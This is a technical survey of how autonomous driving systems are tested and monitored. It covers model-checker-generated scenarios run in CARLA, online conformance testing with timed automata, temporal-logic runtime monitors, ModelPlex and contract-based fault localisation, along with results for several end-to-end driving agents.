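Engineers can still prepare tests for a whole car if the model includes some physics. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta modelled three cars on a three-lane motorway in one-second steps. The car under test stays in the middle lane. The other two accelerate, brake and change lanes within physical limits, and are not allowed to crash on purpose.

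A scenario in VIVAS consists of two successive arrangements of these cars around the tested car. For instance, one car is first ahead on the left and the other alongside on the right, and later both are directly in front. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of the 4,096 possible pairs of arrangements. They turned each pair into a test with a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a formula. For each test, they used a formula meaning that the pair never occurs, so the counterexample was a complete plan for the traffic. This took less than 1,000 seconds for all but two of the scenarios, and at most 1,300 for those two.

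In CARLA, the two surrounding cars followed the plan, written as a list of speeds, distances and lane changes, while one of four publicly available AI agents drove the tested car. Each agent drove 1,728 times, with three sets of starting positions and four kinds of weather. After each run, a monitor checked whether the agent had hit a car in front, whether it had reached its goal, and whether the planned arrangements had occurred. If the arrangements hadn't occurred, the run resembled an inconclusive test.

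| Agent | Scenarios that occurred at least once (of 144) | Runs that matched the plan (of 1,728) | Runs with a collision with a car in front | Such collisions in matching runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 81 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 610 | 228 | 85 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 18 |

The plans covered all 144 scenarios in the model, but only 24% to 63% of them in the simulator, depending on the agent. In the model, the tested car cruised at a constant 5 metres per second, but the agents' speeds varied by up to 1 metre per second either way, and the scripted cars ended up too far ahead or behind. The simulated cars could also accelerate and brake much harder than those in the model, and the scripted cars sometimes hit each other.

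Goyal and colleagues suggest making the scripted cars drive relative to the tested car instead of covering fixed distances, but CARLA's scenario tool lacked the commands for this. A tester could still prepare such a script in advance by including rules for how the cars react, as in Scenic's scenarios.

The tests found faults. In one run at night in heavy rain, a car cut in from the right, and InterFuser kept its throttle at 75% with the other car already in its lane, braking only after the collision. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather. Starting positions mattered more than weather. The other cars cut in more closely when they started four metres behind InterFuser, so it hit one in 160 of those 576 runs, compared with 93 of the remaining 1,152.

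TCP had few collisions because it stopped whenever a car approached in the next lane, and it failed to reach its goal in 1,020 runs. It behaved like the parked car in the toy example, and only the separate check on reaching the goal revealed the problem.

Across the four agents, 537 of the 722 runs with collisions did not match the plan, some perhaps because of the collision itself. A tester who discarded every run that missed its test purpose would therefore discard most of the collisions. The mismatches reduce the coverage a tester can guarantee with a prepared suite, but the failures the suite finds are still real.

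### Tests that are hard but passable

Scripted traffic works better when the other cars don't have to react to the tested car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a scenario adverse if the tested car has to give way. A car on the main road is then allowed to keep its speed, so a tester can fix its whole movement in advance, and the tested car is still responsible for avoiding a collision.

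They also argue against traffic that reacts to the tested car. Such traffic can easily cause an accident that no driver could have prevented, for instance by cutting in at the last moment, and they consider designing reactive traffic that is demanding but fair to be as complex as designing a safe autopilot. They cite an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a test tool with reactive traffic, in which the other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents. But scripted traffic can be just as unfair if the tested car has the right of way. In another test method, where vehicles started from random positions and kept a constant speed, those vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

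*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) makes sure a test is passable by calculating it from what the tested car can physically do. Suppose the tested car is travelling at speed v, at distance x from the point where its route meets the main road. A second car approaches on the main road at the speed limit L, and a third is stationary on the tested car's route beyond the meeting point. Let T be the time the tested car needs to cover x while accelerating, V the speed it then has, and B(v) the distance it needs to stop from speed v. The tested car can safely wait if B(v) ≤ x. It can safely go first if the approaching car is at least L · T from the meeting point and the stationary car is at least B(V) beyond it.

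For example, suppose the tested car is 12 metres from the meeting point and travelling at 4 metres per second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives after 2 seconds, at 8 metres per second. At a speed limit of 15 metres per second, the approaching car could cover 30 metres in that time, so it must start at least that far away. If the tested car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 8 metres to stop behind the stationary car. The hardest test in which the tested car can still go first therefore places the approaching car 30 metres from the meeting point and the stationary car 8 metres beyond it (ignoring the lengths of the cars). If either is closer, the tested car should wait, which it can do because it needs only 2 metres to stop from its initial speed.

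The researchers tested four modular autopilots in this way, namely Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. All eight made unsafe decisions near the boundary between waiting and going, often because they overestimated how quickly the car could get across. At junctions with yield signs, seven of them each failed between 48% and 72% of the tests in this way, and LMDrive failed regardless of where the other cars were. These rates don't predict accidents on the road, since the tests concentrate on the hardest cases. But every failure was the autopilot's fault, because a safe response existed. By contrast, 25 of the 104 accidents the group examined from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking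 of driving agents, were not the tested car's fault.

The calculation could also reduce the number of tests needed. If a car can go first with 30 metres to spare, it should also be able to with 40, so a few tests at the boundary should cover all the easier cases. Prepared suites often rely on one test to represent many in this way.

An earlier paper by the group, *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2023), used symmetry in a similar way. It considered a junction with four entrances and one car at each, which can turn left, turn right or go straight on, giving 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Grouping those that differ only by a rotation of the junction leaves 24 classes. The group ran scenarios from several classes on LGSVL's built-in controllers, with a monitor checking six traffic rules, and found five defects. For instance, when two cars reached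 a stop sign at the same time, the one on the right should have gone first, but the simulator let them go in the order it had created them.

The symmetry turned out to be unreliable. In one class, three of the four rotations broke the rule that only one car may be in the junction at a time. The simulator was using an off-centre zone to decide whether the junction was free. A suite with one test per class could have missed the fault.

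Passing a hard test also did not guarantee passing an easier one. Apollo and all four end-to-end autopilots sometimes passed a test but had an accident or broke a traffic rule in an easier version. This happened at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected scenario types. Li and colleagues call such autopilots irrational. Even a vehicle that should be irrelevant can change an autopilot's decision. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but when the testers added another car 10 metres behind that one, it waited for both to pass.

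A further assumption is that if a run is safe, the autopilot would also be safe starting from any state it passed through. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 metres per second, reached 6.3 metres per second on the way, and crossed a junction safely. When the testers started it from the point where it had reached 6.3, at that speed and with the approaching car in the same position as before, it accelerated less and crashed. All eight autopilots showed similar inconsistencies when accelerating, and seven of them did when braking.

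Li and colleagues conclude that developers will have to design autopilots to be consistent before coverage figures can support strong safety claims, and they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee consistency in end-to-end systems. Online testing has the same problem, because it also runs a finite number of tests, from which it is hard to infer what the controller will do in untested situations.

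## The case for choosing each test step during the run

A test prepared in advance works only if someone has correctly predicted what the controller will do. When the driving agents tested by Goyal and colleagues drove faster or slower than predicted, the scripted cars ended up in the wrong places. An online tester could have measured the deviation as it happened and adjusted the other cars' next moves.

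Choosing each test step during the run helps when more than one reaction is correct. A car that comes up behind a cyclist, for example, may slow down or change lanes, and the most useful next input depends on which it has just done. An online tester can pick that input after seeing the reaction, so it doesn't need a branch for every correct reaction, as a test prepared in advance does.

Larsen, Mikucionis and Nielsen describe two practical benefits of online testing in *Online Testing of Real-Time Systems Using UPPAAL*. The tool stores only a small part of the model at any moment, which makes it easier to handle models with too many states. A test can also run for hours or even days, through long and stressful sequences of inputs. They also explain that a good model leaves much of the system's behaviour open because it often combines several components whose actions can interleave, it should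 give programmers some freedom, and testers usually care more about an abstract requirement than about its details. For example, a requirement might be that an output comes between 2 and 5 time units from now, with the exact moment left to the system.

Choosing each test step during the run is useful even when the controller is fully deterministic. A black-box tester knows the model but not the code, so the tester cannot predict what the controller will do.

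Online testing lacks some advantages of prepared test suites. Nobody can inspect the test before it runs, and the tester learns only afterwards which parts of the model it covered. A tester can record a failing run and replay its inputs, but once a new version of the software reacts differently, the remaining inputs may no longer fit the situation.

### The basic loop

An online tester cannot see the controller's internal state, and because the model is nondeterministic, several of the model's states often match the run so far. The tester therefore keeps a set, Z, of all the matching states.

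1. Put the model's starting state into Z, along with any states the model can reach from there by invisible internal steps.
2. Choose whether to send an input, wait for an output, or stop.
3. After sending an input, replace Z with the states that the model can reach from Z through that input.
4. After waiting, do the same with the output that arrived. If the time-out passed without an output, keep only the quiescent states in Z.
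5. If Z is empty, stop with the verdict "fail". Otherwise go back to step 2.

After each input, output or silence β, the tester replaces Z with the set {z′ : z →β z′ for some z in Z}. If the tester stops while Z still contains a state, the verdict is "pass".

Z is the set "*m* after σ" from the definition, computed for the trace σ that the run has followed. The tester sends only inputs that at least one state in Z accepts, so Z can become empty only through an output or a silence that the model does not allow. The loop therefore checks the ioco condition for one trace at a time.

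The amended brake/go model illustrates the loop. From *Waiting*, "clear" leads either to *Free*, where the car must drive off, or to the silent state *Patient*. From *Patient*, a second "clear" leads only to *Free*.

| Step | Tester's choice | Controller's response | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | {*Waiting*} |
| 1 | send "clear" | | {*Free*, *Patient*} |
| 2 | wait | silence | {*Patient*} |
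| 3 | send "clear" | | {*Free*} |
| 4 | wait | "go" | {*Waiting*} |
| 5 | send "obstacle" | | {*Blocked*} |

The tester waits again. If the controller brakes, Z becomes {*Waiting*} and the test continues. If it outputs nothing or outputs "go", Z becomes empty and the controller fails the test.

The silence at step 2 let the tester rule out *Free*. If the controller had driven off at once, Z would have been {*Waiting*} at that point, and the tester could have sent the obstacle two steps earlier. Either way, the tester computes only the branch that occurs.

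TorX, the tool from the Dutch project, derives each step from the model on demand. Larsen and colleagues mention versions for models written in Promela and LOTOS, two languages for concurrent processes. Most tools that prepare tests in advance must first determinise the model, which means building a graph of every set Z that could arise in a run. A model with *n* states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 of these sets, though few models come near that limit. An online tester computes only the sets that its own run passes through.

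The loop does not specify how to choose in step 2, and the simplest policy is to choose at random. The loop also omits the tester's computing time, during which a real car keeps moving.

### Clocks and a model of the surroundings

TorX does not support real time. It would not distinguish a controller that brakes after 0.3 seconds from one that brakes after 3 seconds, as long as both brake before the time-out. Larsen and colleagues extended its approach in a tool called T-UPPAAL, later known as UPPAAL-TRON. Its models are timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Transitions can depend on a clock's value and can reset it.

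Suppose that in a timed version of the toy model, "obstacle" resets a clock *x*, and "brake" must follow while *x* is between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. A state of the model now consists of a location, such as *Blocked*, and a clock value. After 0.3 seconds without an output, Z contains *Blocked* with *x* = 0.3, so the software has not violated the model. After 0.6 seconds Z is empty, because the model does not allow *x* to pass 0.5 without a "brake". The tester therefore checks the passing of time as an observation, and the model determines how long the software may go without an output.

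If the model also includes a hidden delay, such as an unknown processing time of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds before the clock starts, Z contains infinitely many clock values, which UPPAAL-TRON stores as inequalities. The theoretical case for online testing is strongest here, because no algorithm can determinise every timed automaton. Larsen and colleagues note that many offline methods therefore limit or forbid timing uncertainty in the model. An online tester determinises the model only along the trace it has observed, so it can accept a much wider range of models.

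The tool's second addition is a separate model of the environment. The tester sends only inputs that this model allows at that moment, so it doesn't waste time on situations that cannot arise. The conformance relation changes to match. For an implementation *s*, a specification *t* and an environment *e*:

*s* **rtioco**ₑ *t* if and only if, for every timed trace σ of *e*, out((*s*, *e*) after σ) ⊆ out((*t*, *e*) after σ).

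This relation is ioco with time, limited to what the environment can do. Larsen and colleagues illustrate it with a coffee machine. A customer who presses the button less than 30 time units after paying gets weak coffee, and one who waits more than 50 gets strong coffee. Weak coffee must arrive 10 to 30 units after the button press, and strong coffee 30 to 50 units after it. A machine that delivers strong coffee after 40 units and weak coffee after 5 violates the specification, because the weak coffee comes too soon. But it conforms for a customer who always waits at least 60 units before pressing the button, since that customer never gets weak coffee.

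For a car, the environment model can describe how pedestrians and other vehicles move. It also receives the controller's outputs, so it can keep the simulated surroundings consistent with what the car has done, as a closed loop requires. Li and colleagues criticise reactive traffic for last-moment cut-ins that no driver could survive, and a modeller could forbid these in the environment model.

As the coffee machine example also shows, an environment model that is too restrictive hides real faults. Passing tests in which pedestrians never run does not show that a controller can handle pedestrians who do. But a system that conforms in one environment also conforms in every more restricted one, so it is enough to test in the most permissive environment the car will face.

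### Steering towards a test purpose

A tester that chooses at random may drive a car for a long time before it produces a near-collision. *TESTOR* (Marsso, Mateescu and Serwe, 2018) describes a way to aim for one. Horel and colleagues used the TESTOR tool to compute complete test graphs in advance, but it can also extract a single test while it explores the model. Its creators designed this mode with online testing in mind.

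TESTOR combines the model with the test purpose and marks the states in which the purpose is fulfilled. A solver then looks for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a marked one. The tester sends the inputs in the plan. When the controller produces an allowed output that is not in the plan, the solver looks for a new plan from the model's new state. If there is none, the verdict is inconclusive. The published algorithm adds a continuation for every allowed output, but in an online test only the output that occurs needs one.

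In the amended toy model, the first plan for the purpose "the car drives off and then brakes for an obstacle" is "clear", "go", "obstacle", "brake". If the controller stays silent after "clear", the model is in *Patient*, and the solver finds the same four actions as its new plan. This time the controller has to output "go" or fail the test. In the original model, the controller could stay silent after every "clear", and the tester would keep sending it forever. A test with such a loop needs an overall time limit.

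The solver caches its results, so the total computation for repeated searches grows only in proportion to the size of the determinised graph that combines model and purpose. But it cannot always save work by exploring only a small part of the model. When the purpose is unreachable, the solver has to explore everything reachable from the current state to establish this.

Writing a purpose also takes care. In Marsso and colleagues' encryption-hardware example, the obvious purpose lists three inputs and the expected output. TESTOR allows any unlisted action in between, so a test could first switch the device to decryption and only then to encryption. To get the simple sequence, the tester has to add transitions to refusal states, which mark where the tool stops exploring. By the same rule, a test for the purpose above may begin with an obstacle and a "brake" before the car first drives off.

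### What "sound" and "complete" mean for a random tester

An online tester has no fixed test suite that could be exhaustive, so completeness has to be defined differently. Larsen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their random tester never gives a conforming system the verdict "fail" (soundness) and, if testing continues indefinitely, eventually fails a non-conforming system with probability one (completeness).

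Even a complete tester can take years to expose a fault. Suppose the toy controller has a fault that appears only after ten "clear" signals in a row from a restart, and a complete tester chooses between "clear" and "obstacle" with equal probability. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the fault, so the tester needs about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. At two seconds per input, that takes 17 hours. If the fault needs twenty "clear" signals, it takes about four years.

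The example also shows why restarting the system is one of the tester's basic moves. A run may enter a part of the model from which it can reach the fault only after a restart.

The proof assumes that the system under test accepts every input at all times, never blocks the passage of time, and never has a choice between an output and anything else. It also assumes that the system is deterministic, so the same inputs at the same times always produce the same outputs. Under their assumptions, Larsen and colleagues can use earlier results to reduce the problem to whole time units, so the tester has to try only whole-unit delays. In continuous time, a random delay would almost surely miss any one exact moment.

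Determinism is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for a car. Driving software consists of many modules that exchange messages, and small timing differences can change a decision even when the road traffic is identical. A random tester may still find faults in such a system, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

### Scenarios for a single component

A whole car is difficult to test online, and one alternative is to test its components one at a time. Online tools for testing single components have to fit the way those components run. Many are synchronous, meaning that at each tick they read all their inputs, compute, and write all their outputs. Messages between components take an unpredictable time to arrive. Engineers call such a system globally asynchronous, locally synchronous (GALS).

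*Asynchronous Testing of Synchronous Components in GALS Systems* presents a method for testing one synchronous component of a GALS system, with an example inspired by autonomous cars. A unit test of a component needs realistic inputs and an oracle, which is a rule for judging the outputs. Both are difficult to write by hand, and engineers easily make mistakes. The method therefore derives them from an asynchronous model of the whole system. It uses conformance test generation to produce sequences of messages between the components, then turns these into constraints on the tested component's inputs and an oracle for its outputs, which together form a test scenario.

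The control model described earlier is a translation of the model behind this work, so its decision component, which plans the route, can serve as an example. A tester that picked positions at random could place the car on one street and, a moment later, on another across town. In the model of the whole car, the position changes only when the car moves, so in any scenario derived from it, the car can get from each position to the next. The tester can also check the component's answer against the routes in the model that avoid blocked streets.

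Marsso's thesis, *On model-based testing of GALS systems* (2019), places the method in a wider programme that treats synchronous components and communication protocols separately before combining them. Her case studies show that formalising even old and widely used specifications is useful. While modelling a cryptographic function from the 1980s, she found mistakes in the code and test vectors of two ISO standards. For protocols, TESTOR generates test cases or a complete test graph to run on a physical implementation.

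The component tests are online only in a limited sense. The method derives each scenario from the model before the component runs, so the order of events is largely fixed by then. The choice of concrete values within the constraints can still be left to the run. Some testing tools for synchronous programs, such as Lurette from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, make that choice at each tick, taking the component's last outputs into account. *Lurette 107* describes testing as an iterative process. When an oracle reports a violation, the cause may be an error in the design or the code, or a wrong or imprecise specification. Once the violations stop, the tester refines the scenarios to improve coverage.

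Marsso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their control model "can directly be used to test the control of an AV", but they had not yet done so online.

### Scenarios in temporal logic

The tools described so far start from a single model of everything the system may do. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* that such a model would be too complex to write for a group of cooperating robots. They add that a fixed sequence of test steps is often unsuitable because the robots act autonomously, and that robots may join or leave during a test.

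In SCSL, the Scenario Specification Language, each scenario describes one aspect of behaviour, and the tester combines scenarios in sequence or in parallel. A scenario has a precondition that activates it and formulas in linear temporal logic that must hold while it is active. The main operators are **G** (in every cycle), **F** (in some present or future cycle), **X** (in the next cycle) and **U** (until). Formulas alone often allow unwanted behaviour, so a scenario can also contain small pieces of ordinary code that update auxiliary variables for the formulas to use.

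The tester can use the same kind of formula to check a system or to stimulate it, depending on the frame, which lists the signals the tester may change. For the toy controller, one scenario could state **G**(obstacle ⇒ **X** brake), meaning that the controller always brakes in the cycle after an obstacle appears. With an empty frame, the tester only observes, and reports a failure if the formula is violated. Another scenario could state **G**(go ⇒ **X** obstacle) and list the obstacle signal in its frame. The tester would then make the formula true by presenting an obstacle whenever the car drives off.

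Another construct, the collaboration, records which components are taking part and how their signals connect. Scenarios can change it during the run. For example, if a robot is lost, a scenario deletes the robot and all its connections, and the other scenarios then skip it. Scenarios can also add new robots. A tester could use this in road traffic when vehicles enter or leave a scene.

The tool translates each scenario into an automaton and then into C++ code. An observer keeps a set of active states and reports a violation when the set is empty, as in the basic loop. For a stimulating scenario, a constraint solver computes suitable values during the run, based on the latest outputs. The tool also generates a test suite in advance by exploring the possible sequences of scenarios and storing concrete values for them. SCSL therefore mixes online and offline testing.

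Its demonstration uses three simulated rovers rather than road cars. The rovers have to retrieve three items from a plane with exclusion zones that destroy any rover entering them. The stored suite places the items and zones and starts the mission. The test environment then acts as the command centre, sending orders based on the rovers' reports.

In one test, a simulated GPS fault froze the third rover's reported position after five seconds. The rover drove into an exclusion zone, and within five seconds the command centre had reassigned its item to the second rover. The test passed because the rovers retrieved all three items and two of the rovers survived. Anyone writing a fixed list of commands would have had to predict which rover would be free to take over, and when. But since the command centre was part of the test environment, the reassignment is better evidence of the tester's ability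 to react than of how well the rovers work.

The observers for the third rover all reported a pass even though the rover was destroyed, because their formulas treat entering an exclusion zone as an acceptable way for a scenario to end. Only a separate scenario checks whether the whole mission succeeds. An equivalent rule for a car would count a crash as an acceptable end to a journey, so anyone adapting the language to road traffic would need stricter formulas.

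The tests exposed a genuine fault in which a rover failed to follow the only possible path around an exclusion zone. Peleska and colleagues also varied the distance to the items and the deadline for reaching them. The rovers passed with 15 steps to cover in 20 seconds, and failed when the deadline was 10 seconds or the distance was 25 steps. These results show that the method works on a small example, but not how well it would work with a car's speed and sensors.

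### The record on car controllers

Nobody appears to have published an online conformance test of a road car's controller since 2022. In such a test, a tool chooses each input from a formal model and checks the controller's response against that model. Scenic and STADA can both adjust traffic while the tested car drives, but neither starts from a model of the controller. One missing piece is a suitable model, because the control and perception models of Marsso and colleagues each supply only part of it.

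Two recent projects come close to this approach, though one mainly shares its vocabulary. That one, FORESEEN, is an Italian research project, coordinated by the University of Pisa, on detecting attacks against self-driving cars. According to its *Project Overview*, it aims to use formal methods to generate simple tests that can run online with a vehicle's limited computing resources. But its *Deliverable D4.1* (2025) uses "on-line test generation" to mean writing rules for a monitor. One such rule would trigger a warning when a car in a platoon changes its acceleration while the leader drives steadily and the gap in front falls below 12 metres.

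The researchers derived their rules from 2,016 simulated platoon runs, 1,920 of which included an attack on a car's sensors or actuators. They set the parameters of each attack before the run, so no tester chose inputs in response to what the cars did. They left validating the method to later stages of the project. The rules may prove useful for detecting attacks, but they are not online tests in the conformance-testing sense.

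*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) comes closer, because it examines real driving software. Autoware's controller node receives a waypoint and the vehicle's state, and computes a steering angle and an acceleration. The researchers formally verified a model of this task, then checked whether the node's behaviour in simulation conformed to it. One condition was that the car eventually comes within a set distance of the waypoint, at a speed in a given range.

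A scenario file written beforehand defined the traffic in these simulations. A logging function saved the node's inputs and commands to files, which the monitor examined after the run. The researchers consider the monitor light enough to run while the car drives, and they leave using it to enforce safety to future work. Even if the monitor ran during the drive, the scenario file would determine the inputs. An online conformance test would instead need a tool that uses the verified model to choose the next waypoint or obstacle after each command from the node.

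## The case for monitoring without steering the test

A monitor for Autoware's controller node doesn't need a tool to choose the next waypoint or obstacle. It subscribes to the topics that carry the node's messages and compares the messages with a specification, without affecting how the car drives.

A monitor only observes, so it works on public roads, where an engineer can't tell a cyclist to swerve or a lorry to brake. It also doesn't depend on traffic following a plan. In the VIVAS experiments, most of the collisions happened in runs that had missed the planned scenario, and the monitor still recorded them. The specification can be as small as a single rule, whereas a tester who chooses inputs needs a model of what may happen next.

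Monitoring can also continue after release, when cars encounter traffic situations that nobody thought to test. Schallau, Schmid and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), note that the safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to explore unknown scenarios as well as known ones. The methods it recommends include fleet tests and field experience, which produce driving that a monitor can check.

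### From a formula to a monitor

Engineers usually write the rule in a temporal logic with time limits. "Brake within 200 ms of an obstacle report" becomes

**G**(obstacle ⇒ **F**[0, 200 ms] brake),

which means that at every moment, if there is an obstacle report, a "brake" follows no more than 200 milliseconds later.

A monitor can't observe future events, so a tool first rewrites the formula to refer only to the past. The rewritten formula requires that if a report arrived exactly 200 ms ago, a "brake" has occurred since. The monitor therefore needs to store only the times of reports that no "brake" has followed yet. Each "brake" clears all the stored times, and the formula is violated if a stored time becomes 200 ms old.

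| Time | Event | Unanswered reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | obstacle | 100 | undecided until 300 |
| 250 ms | brake | none | answered after 150 ms |
| 400 ms | obstacle | 400 | undecided until 600 |
| 500 ms | obstacle | 400, 500 | undecided until 600 |
| 600 ms | none | 500 | violation: the report from 400 has expired |
| 640 ms | brake | none | the report from 500 answered after 140 ms |

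The controller braked in response to every report, but it was 40 ms late once. If the recording had stopped at 550 ms, the monitor could not have reached a verdict on the last two reports. Under the usual definition, a finite recording violates a formula only if every possible continuation violates it. A rule without a deadline, such as "the car eventually brakes", can therefore never fail. A rule that begins with **G** can fail, but it can never finally pass, because a later report may go unanswered.

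For an end-to-end network, which has no obstacle reports, the monitor would need another source of information about obstacles.

For speeds and distances, a monitor can also compute by how much the car keeps or breaks a rule. Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (2020), connected CARLA to rtamt, a library that generates such monitors from formulas. They tested an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The required distance came from a widely used formula called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

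*d* = max{0, *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*}.

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* the speed of the car in front, and ρ the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at *c*. With the values Zapridou and colleagues used (ρ = 0.05 s, *a* = 5.4, *b* = 2.9 and *c* = 9.8 m/s²), two cars travelling at 10 m/s need a gap of 13.6 metres. The margin is therefore 1.4 metres for a gap of 15 metres and −1.6 metres for a gap of 12 metres.

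The car drove the same route with two cruise control settings. It broke the rule at the second traffic light both times, so a plain pass or fail would not have distinguished the settings, but the margins did. With one setting, the car was far too close for more than 300 simulation steps, or 15 seconds, while with the other it was slightly too close and soon corrected itself.

### Checking each step against a verified model

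A monitor for "no collision" reports a violation only after the collision. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to warn earlier. Engineers first write a model of the controller and the physics around it, and prove that every behavior the model allows is safe. A theorem prover then derives a monitor that checks whether the model allows each observed step.

The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres and contains 6, and the controller sets the flow at least once every 2 seconds. The model allows any inflow that cannot fill the tank before the next decision, here up to 2 litres per second. If the controller chooses 3, the *controller monitor* rejects the command before the valve moves. If it chooses 2, the tank should contain 8 litres one second later. If the sensor shows 9 litres instead, the decision was allowed but the water did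 not behave as modelled, and the *model monitor* raises an alarm.

Both checks start from one logical question: does the model have a run that leads from the earlier measurement to the later one? That would be hard to answer while a system is running, because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations. The prover therefore works through the model in advance until only arithmetic is left. For the tank, with level *x*, maximum *m*, flow *f* and at most ε seconds between decisions, the result is

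−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺,  0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε,  *x* ≥ 0,  *x*⁺ ≥ 0,

where *t* is the time since the last decision and a plus sign marks the later value. The monitor only has to insert the measured numbers. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes this check, every measured state is safe.

Like ioco, the ModelPlex check lets the controller take any action the model allows. An online tester has to track the set of states the model may be in, but ModelPlex compares two measured states directly, so it needs a measurement of every variable the model changes.

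*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the technique to a neural network that drives on a motorway, and illustrates it with a simpler controller that sets a car's velocity. The check requires that the car's position *p* does not change during the decision (*p*⁺ = *p*), that the new velocity *v*⁺ keeps the position above zero for the next *T* seconds (*p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0), and that the timer restarts (*t*⁺ = 0). If the car is at 10 metres and *T* is half a second, a velocity of −15 metres per second is allowed because it would take the car to 2.5 metres, but −25 is not because it would take the car to −2.5. The check uses only values from before and after the decision, so it works even if nobody can explain how the network chose the velocity.

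A car's behavior can still deviate from the model between two measurements. Mitsch and Platzer address this with a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether the current command would stay safe until the next decision if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the deviation has no limit, no monitor can guarantee safety. Exact equations such as *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ also need some tolerance for sensor error, or the monitor would constantly raise alarms.

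In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor caught an excessive inflow at 4 seconds. An unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor caught it when it next ran, at 14 seconds. The controller monitor would have missed this because the command was allowed. Mitsch and Platzer also generated monitors from earlier models of cars, trains and robots. The controller monitor for a cruise control contained 78 operators and took about 3 seconds to generate, but they did not drive a car with it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later turned verified models into verified executable programs and evaluated the controller and monitors on commercially available robot hardware.

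### Finding the component at fault

When a simulated car crashes, a monitor for the whole car cannot tell whether perception or control was to blame. The developers of VIVAS addressed this with contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used four main guarantees:

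- The tested car never hits a car in front.
- The driving agent brakes whenever it is in danger, meaning that a car ahead in its lane is no farther away than its braking distance plus one metre.
- Perception places the other cars in the correct lane, with an allowed error of 2 metres along the road.
- Control brakes whenever the positions estimated by perception indicate danger.

A model checker first proved that if perception and control both satisfy their contracts, the agent must satisfy its own. So if the agent violates its contract, at least one of the two components must have violated its own, which identifies the part at fault. If the agent violates its contract but neither component does, the mistake is in the monitoring set-up. A component can also violate its contract while the agent satisfies its own, either because the fault did no harm this time or because the component's contract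 is too strict.

Goyal and colleagues ran the InterFuser agent through the 144 VIVAS scenarios in two kinds of weather. It crashed in 62 of the 288 runs. Perception broke its contract in 169 runs and control in 127, so many of the violations occurred in runs without a crash. To find the causes of the crashes, they looked only at the last unbroken period of danger before each one. The agent broke its contract in 57 of these periods. Both components were at fault in 51 of them, perception alone in five and control alone in one.

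They then divided control into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. Of the 52 periods in which control failed, both parts failed in 41, the planner alone in eight and the decision component alone in three. In those three, the planner had recognised the danger but the car did not brake. From such cases, a developer can see which part to examine. When every part has failed, the monitor can't establish which failure caused the crash.

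In three further crashes, the agent and its components satisfied all their contracts. Another car hit the tested car while changing lanes, and the set-up wrongly counted this as a frontal collision.

A broken contract doesn't prove that the car could have avoided the crash. Only one of the 62 crashes had a gap longer than the braking distance at any point in the final period of danger. In many runs, other cars had cut in too closely. This measure may be too pessimistic, since it treats the car ahead as stationary, but the result is a reason to report avoidable crashes separately.

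The perception contract also makes monitoring less attractive by limiting where it can be done. To check the contract, the monitor needs the true position of every nearby car, which is available in a simulator but not on a public road.

### Judging after the run

A monitor that runs inside a released car needs its own safety assurance. Schallau and colleagues avoid this by recording the drive and checking it later. Their method divides the recording into segments, classifies the scenario in each, and checks the requirements with temporal-logic monitors. Developers can then see which situations the failures have in common.

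The researchers tried it on three one-tenth-scale model cars that drove around an oval track in a platoon. Each car followed the one ahead, using position and speed data the cars exchanged by radio. The recording covered 30 laps and lasted about eight minutes. The researchers split it wherever a car switched between accelerating and decelerating, which gave 673 segments for the second car and 622 for the third. They labelled each segment with features such as the part of the track, the speed and the distance to the car in front.

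One requirement was adapted from a European standard for messages between vehicles to suit the size of the model cars. A car had to send a new message whenever its speed had changed by more than 0.05 metres per second since the last one. The monitor found 126 violations, which the researchers traced to a previously unknown fault, a missing absolute value in the controller software. The software sent a message when the car sped up but not when it slowed down, which is when the car behind most needs one.

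Another monitor found 64 cases of braking harder than 3 m/s². Most occurred in or just before the tighter of the two curves, which indicated that the cars were entering it too fast and copying the path of the car ahead without adjusting to the track. Three times, the third car braked hard, fell too far behind, and nearly left the track as it cut across the curve.

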